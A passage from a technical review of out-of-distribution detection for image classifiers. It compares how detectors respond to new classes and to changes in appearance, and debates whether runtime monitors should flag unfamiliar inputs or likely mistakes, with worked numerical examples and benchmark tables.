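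The detector that scored best on the classic test used only the average strength and spread of simple visual features, with no information about which digit an image showed. This is a refined version of the colour rule. The result shows that a detector can score almost perfectly on the classic test without recognising a new class, but it doesn't prove that the other detectors work this way.

The energy score's fall to 31.56% is more direct evidence about how it behaves. The full test has 10,000 MNIST digits, 26,032 house numbers and 9,298 USPS digits, so MNIST makes up 22% of the ID images. If the test pools all three sets and energy still achieves about 99.5% on MNIST, its AUROC on the other digits must be about 12%, since 0.22 × 99.5 + 0.78 × 12 is roughly 31. Energy would then rate a letter or a piece of clothing as more familiar than a house number or USPS digit in about seven out of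 eight pairs.

### Subtracting the style

SEM, the score that Yang, Zhou and Liu proposed, tries to remove the effect of appearance. It relies on the assumption that an image's features x consist of a semantic part x_s and a style part x_n that vary independently. Then p(x) = p(x_s)p(x_n), and rearranging gives

SEM = log p(x_s) = log p(x) − log p(x_n).

To estimate p(x), the method takes the features from the network's top layer, compresses them if there are more than 50, and fits a mixture of bell curves to the training images. With ten digit classes, the mixture has ten components. To estimate p(x_n), the method uses the first layer, where each channel responds to a simple pattern such as an edge. It records the mean and standard deviation of each channel's response over the whole image. These statistics discard where the edges are, and so most of the shape, but keep information about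 contrast and texture. The method then fits a second mixture, with three components, to these statistics.

Here are four images with invented values.

| Image | log p(x) | log p(x_n) | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 from MNIST | −4 | −1 | −3 |
| 7 on a house front | −12 | −9 | −3 |
| white R on black | −10 | −1 | −9 |
| photograph of a beach | −24 | −19 | −5 |

On log p(x) alone, the R looks more familiar than the house number. Subtracting the style term reverses the order, because the house number is unusual mostly in its style. But the subtraction also helps the beach, which was 12 units below the house number and is now only two below, because SEM removes the evidence that made the beach easy to reject.

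Before scoring, Yang, Zhou and Liu also fine-tune the network so that the style features of ordinary training images cluster more tightly and lie farther from those of artificially blended images. This raised the near-OOD AUROC in the digit test from 83.03% to 88.47%. Subtraction added little on near-OOD images, where log p(x) alone already reached 87.28%, so most of SEM's advantage over energy there came from modelling the top-layer features. Subtraction helped more on far-OOD images, where it raised the AUROC from 60.80% to 69.73%.

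Even so, 69.73% is low for textures, scenes and objects that look nothing like digits, and SEM's FPR95 on them was 92.50%. Other tests showed its far-OOD weakness more clearly. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and shifted versions of its classes as ID, SEM accepted 99.7% of MNIST digits as ID at the 95% threshold, compared with 82.0% for ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues that rescales logits and alters images. In a test with chest X-rays, SEM separated ID images from CT scans and bone X-rays with an average AUROC of 97.24%, but its AUROC on CIFAR-10 photographs was only 52.50%, compared with 77.05% for the Mahalanobis score.

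### Keeping appearance nearly constant

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky took the opposite approach in *ImageNet-OOD*, the hand-checked set of 637 new classes. Its images come from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as the training set, ImageNet-1K. They should therefore differ from the training images mainly in class rather than appearance.

They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table shows average AUROCs for six of the detectors. ViM and ASH-B are newer detectors that use the features computed just before the logits, and KNN measures the distance to the nearest training images. OpenImage-O contains new classes from a different photo collection, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of the known classes.

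| Detection score | ImageNet-1K vs OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1K vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-Sketch vs ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| largest softmax probability | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% |
| largest logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% |
| energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 39.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 41.8% |
| KNN | 76.0% | 59.3% | 26.3% |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beats the softmax baseline by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, it does slightly worse than the baseline, and the best of the nine detectors, a cosine-based score, beats the baseline by only 0.9 points. In the last column, where drawings of known things count as ID, every detector does worse than guessing, and the newer ones do worse than the baseline. About three times in four, KNN gives a photograph of an unknown object a higher ID score than a drawing of a known one.

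These columns could reflect a difference in difficulty, since a drawing may be further from the training photographs than a new class is. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky therefore matched images by their distance to the closest ImageNet-1K image, measured with a separate network trained without labels on a different photo collection. They used these distances to divide ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-R, a collection of artworks and other renditions of known classes, into 100 groups each. At equal distances, energy, ViM and the related detector ReAct separated the renditions from ImageNet-1K better than they did the new classes in ImageNet-OOD. The result depends on the network's distances reflecting changes in class and style equally, which is hard to verify.

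A single photograph of an ostrich shows the effect without that complication. The original photograph ranked above 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images by the classifier's confidence and by each of three newer detection scores, energy, ViM and ReAct. After a zoom, the classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence, higher than its confidence on 95.3% of those images. But the photograph now ranked above only 83.7% of them by energy, 61.6% by ViM and 61.4% by ReAct.

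They also ran detectors on five networks with random weights. These networks haven't learned anything about any image, so every AUROC should be about 50%. It was for ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors tended to treat blurred images as OOD and noisy images as ID, so some of their response to image quality doesn't depend on training.

### Measuring both shifts by degree

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) question whether images should be divided into ID and OOD. They compare the problem to the sorites paradox, in which removing grains one at a time from a heap of sand eventually leaves no heap, though no single grain makes the difference. Likewise, they argue, there is no precise point at which an image becomes different enough to count as OOD. For example, "African bush elephant" can be a new label even though "African elephant"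 is a training class, and a photograph labelled "athlete" may show a T-shirt, which is also a training class.

The Incremental Shift benchmark therefore measures how far each image has shifted. It takes f, the list of numbers CLIP produces for an image, and multiplies it by a matrix W. The first half of the result represents the image's meaning and the second half represents its appearance. W is orthogonal, so it rotates the list without losing information.

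To find W, they train on text, where class and style are easy to change separately. For example, "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a piano" when the class changes and "a sketch of a dog" when the style changes. Training adjusts W so that the semantic halves of the two dog texts are closer, by a set margin, than those of the two photo texts. For the appearance halves, the two photo texts must be closer than the two dog texts. Because CLIP places images and texts in a shared space, the same matrix can then split images.

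The split works fairly well. CLIP classified 67.5% of ImageNet-1K images correctly using only the semantic half, compared with 70.1% using both halves. Using only the appearance half, it classified 7.3% correctly. Guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so the appearance half still contains some information about class.

Long and colleagues then measured the distance from each ImageNet-21K image to its tenth-nearest ImageNet-1K image, separately for each half. They divided each of the two distances into eight levels, which gave 64 subsets with 11.6 million images in total. The subset with the greatest change in appearance and the least change in meaning is empty, while the largest subset has 840,241 images. Class and appearance are therefore correlated even within a single source.

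A detector's sensitivity here is the absolute slope of the straight line that best fits its AUROC across the eight levels. For the largest softmax probability, the semantic sensitivity is 5.59, so AUROC rises by 5.59 points per level, or about 39 points from the first level to the eighth. Its covariate sensitivity is 1.95. The table includes the signs of the slopes, which show whether AUROC rises or falls as the shift grows. It also includes results on a second benchmark of computer-generated images in 51 styles, such as watercolour and papercut.

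| Detection score | Real images: semantic | Real images: covariate | Generated images: semantic | Generated images: covariate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| largest softmax probability | +5.59 | −1.95 | +2.33 | +0.23 |
| ODIN | +5.26 | −0.46 | +2.71 | +0.72 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.50 | −1.98 | +2.71 | +2.91 |
| KNN | +6.64 | −2.18 | +3.30 | +1.71 |
| GradNorm | +1.27 | −0.56 | +2.85 | −0.72 |
| RankFeat | +0.79 | +0.83 | +0.91 | −1.03 |

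On real images, most detectors respond mainly to meaning, and a greater change in appearance makes new classes harder to detect. Long and colleagues suggest that the change in appearance interferes with the features that carry meaning. On generated images, a greater change in appearance makes new classes easier to detect for the first four detectors (the sign changes from minus to plus), because a style such as papercut is so pronounced that it looks OOD by itself. The Mahalanobis score becomes slightly more sensitive to style than to meaning on these images. On real images, GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients, and RankFeat, which removes the dominant component of its features, depend less on meaning than the other detectors do.

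The sorites argument is convincing for overlapping labels and crowded photographs, but less so for the digit reader, since R is not a digit. Measuring shift by degree still requires the user to choose a threshold. The degrees also depend on CLIP, which Long and colleagues treat as a fair measure on the assumption that its training was broad enough. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky removed unclear cases, which makes the test cleaner but leaves out the borderline images that a deployed system may encounter.

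### Why do the studies seem to disagree?

In *ImageNet-OOD*, several detectors respond more to appearance than to class, but in the Incremental Shift benchmark, class is the main influence on most of them.

Network size cannot explain this disagreement, since Long et al. and the distance-matching experiment both used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. It doesn't explain the full-spectrum results either, because a ResNet-18 with the softmax score had a near-OOD AUROC of 71.55% when trained on CIFAR-10 but 21.70% when trained on chest X-rays.

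The variety of the training data better explains that second gap. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 photographs of ten kinds of objects, while the X-ray classifier learned from fewer than 5,000 images from one regional image bank. Yang, Zhou and Liu suggest that complex images lead a network to rely on meaning, while simple ones let it rely on other cues. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two tests also use different shifts. Even with ImageNet-1K's 1.2 million varied training photographs, AUROCs could still be below 50% when drawings counted as ID. Variety also cannot explain why the two studies disagree over ImageNet, because both used the same training data.

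The choice of ID images has a large effect within each study. Energy's fall on digits came entirely from adding house numbers and USPS digits to the ID set. In *ImageNet-OOD*, the softmax score's AUROC fell from 79.8% to 46.4% when drawings replaced ordinary photographs as the ID images. But the distance-matching experiment and the Incremental Shift benchmark both used ordinary ImageNet-1K images as ID, so the choice of ID images doesn't explain their disagreement either.

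The two studies covered different ranges of appearance and addressed different questions. ImageNet-21K consists mostly of photographs like those in ImageNet-1K, so even its highest covariate levels are mild compared with the artworks in ImageNet-R. When Long and colleagues added stronger styles, several detectors began to treat style as a sign of OOD. Long and colleagues varied the appearance of new classes, whereas Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested how detectors respond to known classes in a new style. One level of semantic shift is not necessarily the same size as one level of covariate shift, so a ratio such as 5.59 to 1.95 cannot establish that meaning matters almost three times as much as appearance.

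The findings are therefore compatible. Among ordinary photographs, class usually influences these detectors more than style does, but a strong change of style can outweigh class.

### Newer models and fairer tests

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended full-spectrum testing to ImageNet by counting corrupted photographs, renditions and newly collected photographs of known classes as ID. This was a significant challenge for all the methods tested. Data augmentation, which alters training images to make them more varied, helped in both the standard and the full-spectrum tests.

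A full-spectrum test is still biased, because the known classes appear in several styles and the new classes usually come from other sources. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* removes this imbalance. Its first test, ImageNet-X, splits closely related ImageNet classes into known and new groups, so two dog breeds, dalmatians and Great Pyrenees, fall in different groups. Its second test, ImageNet-FS-X, adds corrupted photographs and renditions to both groups, so an unusual style no longer indicates whether the class is known.

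Adding these changes in appearance lowered the AUROC of nine CLIP-based detectors by 3.7 to 7.3 points. The best detector fell from 80.95% to 75.14%, and the ranking of the detectors hardly changed (rank correlation 0.90). CLIP's huge training set therefore doesn't eliminate the difficulty of closely related classes or the effect of appearance. On satellite photographs taken in different years, where the classes were types of buildings and land use, the detectors scored only 51% to 56%.

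Pretraining can help detection, but fine-tuning may undo some of the benefit. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that DINOv2, a large pretrained image model, detects OOD images well, but that simply fine-tuning such models on ID data makes detection worse. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) also treats pretraining data and fine-tuning as separate influences, and finds that a relative version of the Mahalanobis score helps most in models not fine-tuned on ImageNet. A network's size alone is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to either shift.

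Improving a classifier's detection of new classes can also make it less reliable under new conditions. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, outlier exposure improved the detection of most new classes but could significantly reduce accuracy on known classes under covariate shift. *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) tries to avoid such side effects by generating training examples that change the class but keep the appearance. It reports strong full-spectrum results on a 200-class version of ImageNet.

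Current evaluations still include full-spectrum tests. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a version of ASH, the family of methods that includes ASH-B, did best on these tests for ImageNet, ahead of the paper's own method.

### When the weather changes for everything

A change in weather affects known and unknown objects alike. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this by applying the same corruption to known (ID) and unknown (OOD) images. Detectors that relied on statistics from the training data fell to AUROCs of around 50%. Yet the known and unknown images were still far apart in the network's features, along a direction that changed with the corruption.

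Their method, DART, follows this direction using batches of incoming images. It first divides a batch into likely known and likely new images with the softmax score and calculates the average features of each group. For later images, it computes

1 − d_known / (d_known + d_new),

where the two distances are measured to the two averages. An image at distance 2 from the known average and 6 from the new one scores 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. DART uses these scores to divide the next batch, updates the averages gradually, and combines results from several layers. On corrupted ImageNet images, it raised AUROC by at least 9.04 points over earlier methods.

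DART needs a stream with enough unfamiliar images to form their own group, and its main tests used equal numbers of known and new images. The new images also came from other datasets, such as collections of textures and scenes. Blurring the known and new images in the same way removes one difference in appearance but leaves the other differences between the datasets.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much such differences inflate results when researchers fit a detector using OOD examples. Researchers usually fit the detector on half of an OOD dataset and test it on the other half, so a detector that has only learned to recognise that dataset will pass. Lee and Kang instead fitted detectors on several OOD datasets and tested them on one they had left out.

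VarRatio is a score that needs no OOD examples. On ImageNet, its AUROC averaged 89.13% over 11 networks. A simple linear detector fitted to all of a network's features averaged 98.91% under the usual check but 91.65% on datasets left out of the fitting, so only about a quarter of its apparent gain over VarRatio remained. On CIFAR-100, the linear detector's AUROC was 94.51% under the usual check but 74.70% on left-out datasets, which is worse than VarRatio's 80.84%.

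Datasets differ in their classes as well as their appearance, so these figures do not measure covariate shift alone. They also do not apply to every detector that uses OOD data. Lee and Kang found no inflation when they adjusted a single constant on a separate validation dataset, as benchmarks commonly recommend.

The confound that Ahmed and Courville described therefore still affects tests of current networks. The 2022 digit results are a poor guide to its size because they come from a small network and a drastic change of style. The drop of 3.7 to 7.3 points for CLIP is more relevant to vision-language models, but it can't directly replace the earlier figure because ImageNet-FS-X changes the appearance of both known and new classes.

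### One score or several?

A detector that responds to both shifts may still be unable to tell them apart. SAID, the method in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), had the best average results in separate tests of semantic and covariate shift. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that a detector tuned on new classes also flags many covariate shifts. The paper counts this as a success, but that depends on what the user wants flagged. With either method, a low score does not show which kind of shift caused the alarm.

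Jaziri and colleagues prove that no single score can tell a new class from a new condition, except in special cases where the score almost completely determines the input. If a house number and a letter both score 0.6, for example, a batch of only house numbers could have exactly the same scores as a batch of only letters. No threshold or later calculation based on those scores could distinguish the two batches.

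One alternative is to score each shift separately. A logit depends on both the length of an image's feature vector and the angle between that vector and the vector for a class. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) treats length as a measure of covariate shift and angle as a measure of semantic shift, which it calls concept shift. If fading an image halves every feature, the length halves and the angle stays the same. But according to the project's web page, both scores usually change together, since noise also makes it less clear which class an image belongs to.

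*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024) introduces CovariateFlow, a detector built only for changes in image quality. It blurs an image and subtracts the blurred version from the original, which leaves the fine detail. It then estimates how probable that detail is given the blurred version. Sensor noise makes the detail improbable even if the object is familiar. The method suits detecting faults in cameras and scanners, but separating coarse from fine detail is not the same as separating class from condition. A sketch of a dog, for instance, shows the same class as a photograph of a dog but differs from it in both coarse and fine detail.

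Jaziri and colleagues' method, DISC, takes many measurements of each image. It adds different amounts of noise to the image, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and compares the results by pixels, structure, texture and other properties. They trained a small network to identify the type of OOD image from these measurements. With ImageNet as the ID data, the five types were unusually difficult photographs, new classes, corrupted photographs, CIFAR-10 images and MNIST digits. DISC identified the type correctly 62% of the time, compared with 34% for ten standard detection scores combined and at most 23% for any one of them. But with CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the combined standard scores did almost as well as DISC, at 70.8% against 71.3%.

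The small network was trained on labelled examples of every type it had to identify, and several of those types were whole datasets. It could therefore succeed partly by recognising a dataset, as the fitted detectors in Lee and Kang's experiments did. A stricter test would leave entire datasets out of training and have the network identify only whether each of their images shows a new class, a new condition or both.

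## Should a detector flag strange inputs or likely mistakes?

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag an image that belongs to a known class but looks unlike anything in the training data, such as a photo of a house-number digit given to a classifier trained on MNIST.

Some would accept an input from a known class under new conditions, because a good model should generalise to them. Full-spectrum tests are consistent with this view, since they count house numbers as ID. Others would reject the input, because a model's record on ordinary images is weak evidence of how it handles strange ones. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* argues for rejection because covariate shift can make a network's output unreliable. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) adds that new conditions can make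 the classification task ill-posed, even when the classes stay the same. For example, no classifier could read a house number if glare had wiped out most of it. The paper places covariate shifts on a continuum from harmless corruption to damage that invalidates the task, and acknowledges that there is no universal boundary between the two.

A third view is that the answer depends on the model. The detector should accept the image if this particular digit reader gets the house number right, and reject it otherwise.

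### "Cannot or does not want to generalize"

Yang and colleagues offer an alternative definition that is compatible with all three views: OOD detection finds inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". "Cannot" refers to the model's abilities, but since models have no wants, "does not want to" must refer to the people who deploy them.

Yang and colleagues cite game-playing programs, medical images and privacy-sensitive uses as reasons to be conservative about accepting inputs. In such cases, a correct prediction is not enough to justify accepting one. A hospital might reject scans from an unapproved machine even if the model would have diagnosed every one correctly.

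Yang and colleagues conclude that a detection task is valid if it fits what the model should generalise to. The user decides what that is, so two hospitals could label the same scan differently without either being wrong.

### Four inputs and three targets

Suppose the digit reader receives two ordinary digits and two house numbers, and misreads one of each. The last three columns show what a perfect detector would do under each view.

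| Input | Prediction | Flag only new classes | Flag anything unfamiliar | Flag mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear 3 | 3 | accept | accept | accept |
| smudged 4 | 9 | accept | accept | reject |
| 7 on a house front | 7 | accept | reject | accept |
| 5 on a house front | 6 | accept | reject | reject |

The targets lead to the same decision only for the clear 3. The smudged 4 is ID, so a detector of new classes or unfamiliar conditions is supposed to accept it, even though the classifier misreads it. The classifier reads the 7 correctly, but a detector of unfamiliar inputs is supposed to reject it.

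A detector built for any of the three targets would reject the letter R. If we add R to the list, the reader makes three mistakes on five inputs. A perfect detector of new classes catches one of the mistakes and discards no correct answers. A perfect detector of anything unfamiliar catches two but also discards one correct answer.

### Letting the model decide

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, turn the third view into a framework. Let f be a classifier that can output only the classes in a set S, and let x be an input whose true class y may or may not be in S. The target is

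z = +1 if f(x) = y, and z = −1 if f(x) ≠ y.

The detector doesn't have access to y. It computes a score g(x, f) and accepts the input if the score exceeds a threshold τ. It should accept exactly the inputs with z = +1, which are the correctly classified ID and covariate-shifted images. It should reject misclassified images of both kinds and every image of a new class, which f always misclassifies because it can only output classes in S.

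The other two views then become special cases. Rejecting all covariate-shifted images and accepting all ID images is right if the classifier is always wrong on shifted images and never wrong on ID ones. Accepting both groups is right if the classifier is never wrong on either.

Real classifiers fall in between. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly classified 36.2% of the artworks and other renditions in ImageNet-R, and a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image network correctly classified 60.6%. Accepting all the renditions would let through many mistakes, and rejecting them all would discard many correct answers. Rejecting them was also harder with the more accurate classifier. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the softmax score accepted 71.6% of the renditions for the ordinary network and 92.3% for CLIP.

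Averly and Chao tested five detection scores on six networks, with eight datasets of new classes and four of known classes under new conditions. They set the threshold to accept 95% of the correctly classified ID images, instead of the usual 95% of all ID images. Misclassified images tend to have low scores, so a detector that needn't accept them can use a higher threshold. With the softmax score on the ResNet-50, the detector accepted 65.2% of the images in a set of closely related new classes, down from 84.5% under the usual rule.

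The table shows the share of images each score accepted with the same network. A good detector would have a high figure in the second column and low figures in the others.

| Detection score | Misclassified ImageNet photographs | Correctly classified renditions | Misclassified renditions | Textures (new classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| largest softmax probability | 61.7% | 85.8% | 34.2% | 45.1% |
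| largest logit | 70.7% | 51.0% | 5.0% | 36.3% |
| energy | 74.9% | 46.4% | 4.2% | 37.8% |
| ViM | 78.7% | 47.5% | 4.2% | 9.1% |
| GradNorm | 89.6% | 86.0% | 64.1% | 29.3% |

No score is best at everything. ViM rejects textures far better than the softmax score does, but it accepts more of the network's mistakes on ordinary photographs. Averly and Chao found that the softmax score generally did best at separating correct from incorrect predictions on known classes, in both familiar and new conditions.

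For renditions, that verdict depends on how one weighs the two kinds of error. The comparison used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted images that the network classified correctly) with recall (the share of correctly classified images that the detector accepted). F1 was 69.8% for the softmax score and 63.8% for the largest logit. But about 41% of the renditions that the softmax score accepted were misclassified, compared with 15% for the largest logit. At these thresholds, the largest logit is the better choice for someone who minds mistakes much more than refusals.

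Averly and Chao also found that networks with higher accuracy on shifted images had higher F1 scores, and concluded that better generalisation makes mistakes easier to detect. Part of the increase occurs because F1 rises with accuracy even if the detector accepts everything. Such a detector would have an F1 of 53% for the ordinary ResNet-50 on renditions and 75% for CLIP. Using the softmax score gave 69.8% and 80.3%, so its advantage over accepting everything was about 17 points for ResNet-50 and about 5 for CLIP.

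In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) applied the framework to changes made by a real camera. They displayed 2,000 images on a screen and took about 202,000 photographs of them in total, with different exposure settings and with the room lights on or off. Softmax scores tended to be higher at settings where the network was more accurate. This relationship was weaker for three newer detectors, ASH, ReAct and ViM. ViM was the best of the five detectors at finding new classes, but it accepted many photographs even at settings where the network got almost nothing right.

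Human judgement wasn't a reliable guide to the network's mistakes either. With the lights on, a ResNet-50 was right 79.0% of the time at the best settings and 4.5% at the worst. But people struggled to make out some photographs taken at the best settings because they were so pale, and easily recognised some taken at the worst.

### What a perfect detector of strange inputs would miss

A runtime monitor rejects unsafe predictions while a system is operating. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that it should detect the model's mistakes. They define the model's scope as the set of inputs on which the model is correct, and call all other inputs out-of-model-scope.

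One of their reasons is that there is no precise boundary between ID and OOD inputs, a problem Long and colleagues later compared to the paradox of the heap of sand. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images by factors of two, three and four, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%, respectively. We can check whether each prediction is right without deciding how bright an image must be to count as OOD.

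They then tested how much safety a perfect OOD detector would provide, which they could simulate because they knew which dataset each test image came from. Pairing 27 OOD datasets with two types of network gave 54 scenarios. A third involved new classes, a third changes such as blur, and a third adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate alterations that make a network fail. Even with new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's mistakes in most scenarios, because the network also misclassified some ID images. It missed more under the other two kinds of shift and also rejected many correct predictions.

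The 7% depends on how many OOD images are in the test. Suppose a network misclassifies 600 of 10,000 ID images. If the test also contains 10,000 images of new classes, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 10,600 mistakes, or 94%. With only 100 such images, it catches 100 of 700, or 14%. Where new classes are rare, most mistakes may be misclassified ID images, which an OOD detector is supposed to ignore.

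Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that their ranking changed with the target. For instance, the monitor Outside-the-Box was clearly the most cautious when the target was mistakes, but not when it was OOD inputs. It draws a box around the features of the training images and rejects anything outside. Their network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and such images tend to be outliers that stretch the box. Leaving them out raised the average share of mistakes caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose a monitor's threshold, also uses mistakes as the target.

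Mistakes may be the right target even if signs of strangeness are sometimes the best way to find them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Guérin co-wrote, tested three monitors on a network that locates runways in images from a landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the limits the system was designed for. The second flags images with extreme brightness, saturation, entropy or edge content. The third flags images whose internal features in the network fall outside a box drawn around the features from correct detections. The network made a mistake on 20.2% of ordinary test images. The table gives rejections as a percentage of all images.

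| Monitor | Mistakes rejected | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| operating limits | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% |
| internal features | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| all three | 9.7% | 31.1% |

The monitor of internal features caught about as many mistakes as the others while discarding far fewer correct outputs, but it did badly on corrupted images. Under the strongest random noise, the network failed on 81.6% of images, and this monitor caught mistakes on only 4.7%. The simple check of image properties rejected every image, probably because it doesn't depend on the network, whereas noise corrupts the network's internal features as well as its output. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out clearly strange images first. They also say that all three monitors reject too many correct outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

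### A common test for failure detection

Researchers in several fields say they want to catch a classifier's mistakes, but they measure success differently. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, describe three resulting problems. Researchers rarely compare methods from different fields, most tests cover only a few causes of failure, and OOD researchers test whether a detector finds outliers even though their stated purpose is to find mistakes.

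One proposed common measure is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Inputs are accepted one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and the error rate among the accepted inputs is calculated at each step. The AURC is the average of these error rates, so lower is better.

Suppose a detector ranks the four digits in the earlier example from most to least familiar: the 3, the smudged 4, the photographed 7 and the photographed 5. The classifier's error rates on the first one, two, three and four digits are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, so the AURC, which is their average, is 0.33. A detector that moved the 7 ahead of the smudged 4 would have error rates of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/2, averaging 0.21. A better classifier would also lower the AURC. If it learned to read the smudged 4, the AURC of the familiarity ranking would fall to 0.06.

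Including the classifier's accuracy matters because some detection methods change the classifier. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate confidence, ranked its classifier's mistakes better than Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and averages the results. But Monte Carlo dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and it had the better AURC on CIFAR-100, at 0.067 compared with 0.073.

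Jaeger and colleagues tested methods from all these fields on ordinary images, corrupted images, new subtypes of known classes and new classes. No method beat the softmax baselines on all four. With a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis score did slightly better than the softmax score when the new classes came from CIFAR-10 (0.219 compared with 0.238, where lower is better), but much worse on new subtypes of known classes (0.158 compared with 0.070).

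They also found that rounding can make the softmax score perform worse. When a network is very confident, standard 32-bit arithmetic may round many top probabilities to exactly 1, which loses their order. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions from 85.9% to 94.9%. Earlier comparisons may therefore have underrated the softmax baseline.

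### Objections to using mistakes as the target

When the goal is to flag likely mistakes, the inputs a detector should flag can change whenever someone retrains the model. If a new version reads the house-front 5 correctly but misreads the 7, the detector should now flag the 7 instead of the 5, although the images haven't changed. A benchmark therefore can't have one permanent answer key, and results for different classifiers are hard to compare. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a method could even look better by damaging the classifier, if the new mistakes were easy to detect.

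Guérin and colleagues reply that it is simple to work out which inputs the detector should reject for a new model, since this takes only a labelled test set and the model's predictions. AURC also reflects any damage to the classifier. A detector with a fixed target would keep rejecting images that a better model can handle. The operator still has to test the detector again after each model update.

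A prediction can also be correct by luck. A digit reader that guesses at random on images of pure glare will be right about one time in ten, and under the framework, the detector should accept those answers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an input is in scope only if the network's internal representation contains the meaningful features on which its predictions have been shown to rely. If those features are absent, the system should discard the prediction even if it is correct. This requires researchers to identify the features correctly, which is much harder than checking an answer.

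Luck matters less when a detector is judged over many inputs. No detector can tell which guesses will be right, so a sensible one gives all the glare images a low score and loses only the tenth that the model classified correctly. Another option is to make the target the probability of a mistake, which would be 90% for every glare image. A model also may not be guessing when people can't see the answer. The pale photographs in the study by Baek and colleagues came from settings at which the network did far better across hundreds of images than chance would produce with 200 classes.

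New classes raise a different problem, because every answer the digit reader can give to an R is wrong. More training on digits might fix its answer to the smudged 4 but can't fix its answer to the R, so an operator who sees only "likely mistake" doesn't know whether to collect more examples or add a class. Averly and Chao partly address this by reporting results separately for new classes and for mistakes on known ones. Jaeger and colleagues leave misclassified ID images out of their new-class tests, so that those images don't obscure how well a method detects the new classes.

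Flagging likely mistakes also covers only the "cannot" half of Yang and colleagues' definition. A hospital that doesn't want answers on images from an unapproved scanner needs a separate rule, like the operating limits in the runway system.

### Does better detection make a classifier worse?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that researchers must choose deliberately between generalising to new conditions and detecting them. Designers build image networks so that the output stays the same when, for instance, an object moves within the picture. The better this works, the harder it is to detect such changes from the output.

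*The Best of Both Worlds* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that training a network to detect new classes can make it worse at classifying known classes under new conditions. All six of the tested methods that train for detection classified covariate-shifted images less accurately than a softmax baseline, and some leading methods lost about 15% in accuracy under even slight noise.

Their explanation begins with the training objective. Many methods, like outlier exposure, teach the network to be unsure about images from outside its classes. If some of these images resemble known objects in bad weather, the network may become unsure about those objects too. For detectors based on the softmax score, Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound:

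generalisation error ≥ C − √2 · E[L − log K]^½ − 2d.

The generalisation error is the average cross-entropy loss on known classes under new conditions, where the loss on each image is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class. K is the number of known classes, and E is an average over images of new classes. L is the detection loss, which reaches its minimum, log K, when the network spreads its probability evenly. C is a constant that doesn't depend on the network. d measures how different the shifted images are from the new classes. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of possible classifiers, between how much the two disagree on the shifted images and how much they disagree on images of new classes.

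Suppose a digit reader gives every letter a 91% probability of being one digit and 1% for each of the other nine. Then L is 4.15, log K is 2.30, and the middle term subtracts 1.92 from the bound. If training makes the reader give each digit a 10% probability for every letter, L falls to 2.30 and the middle term becomes zero, so the lower bound on the error for photographed digits rises by 1.92.

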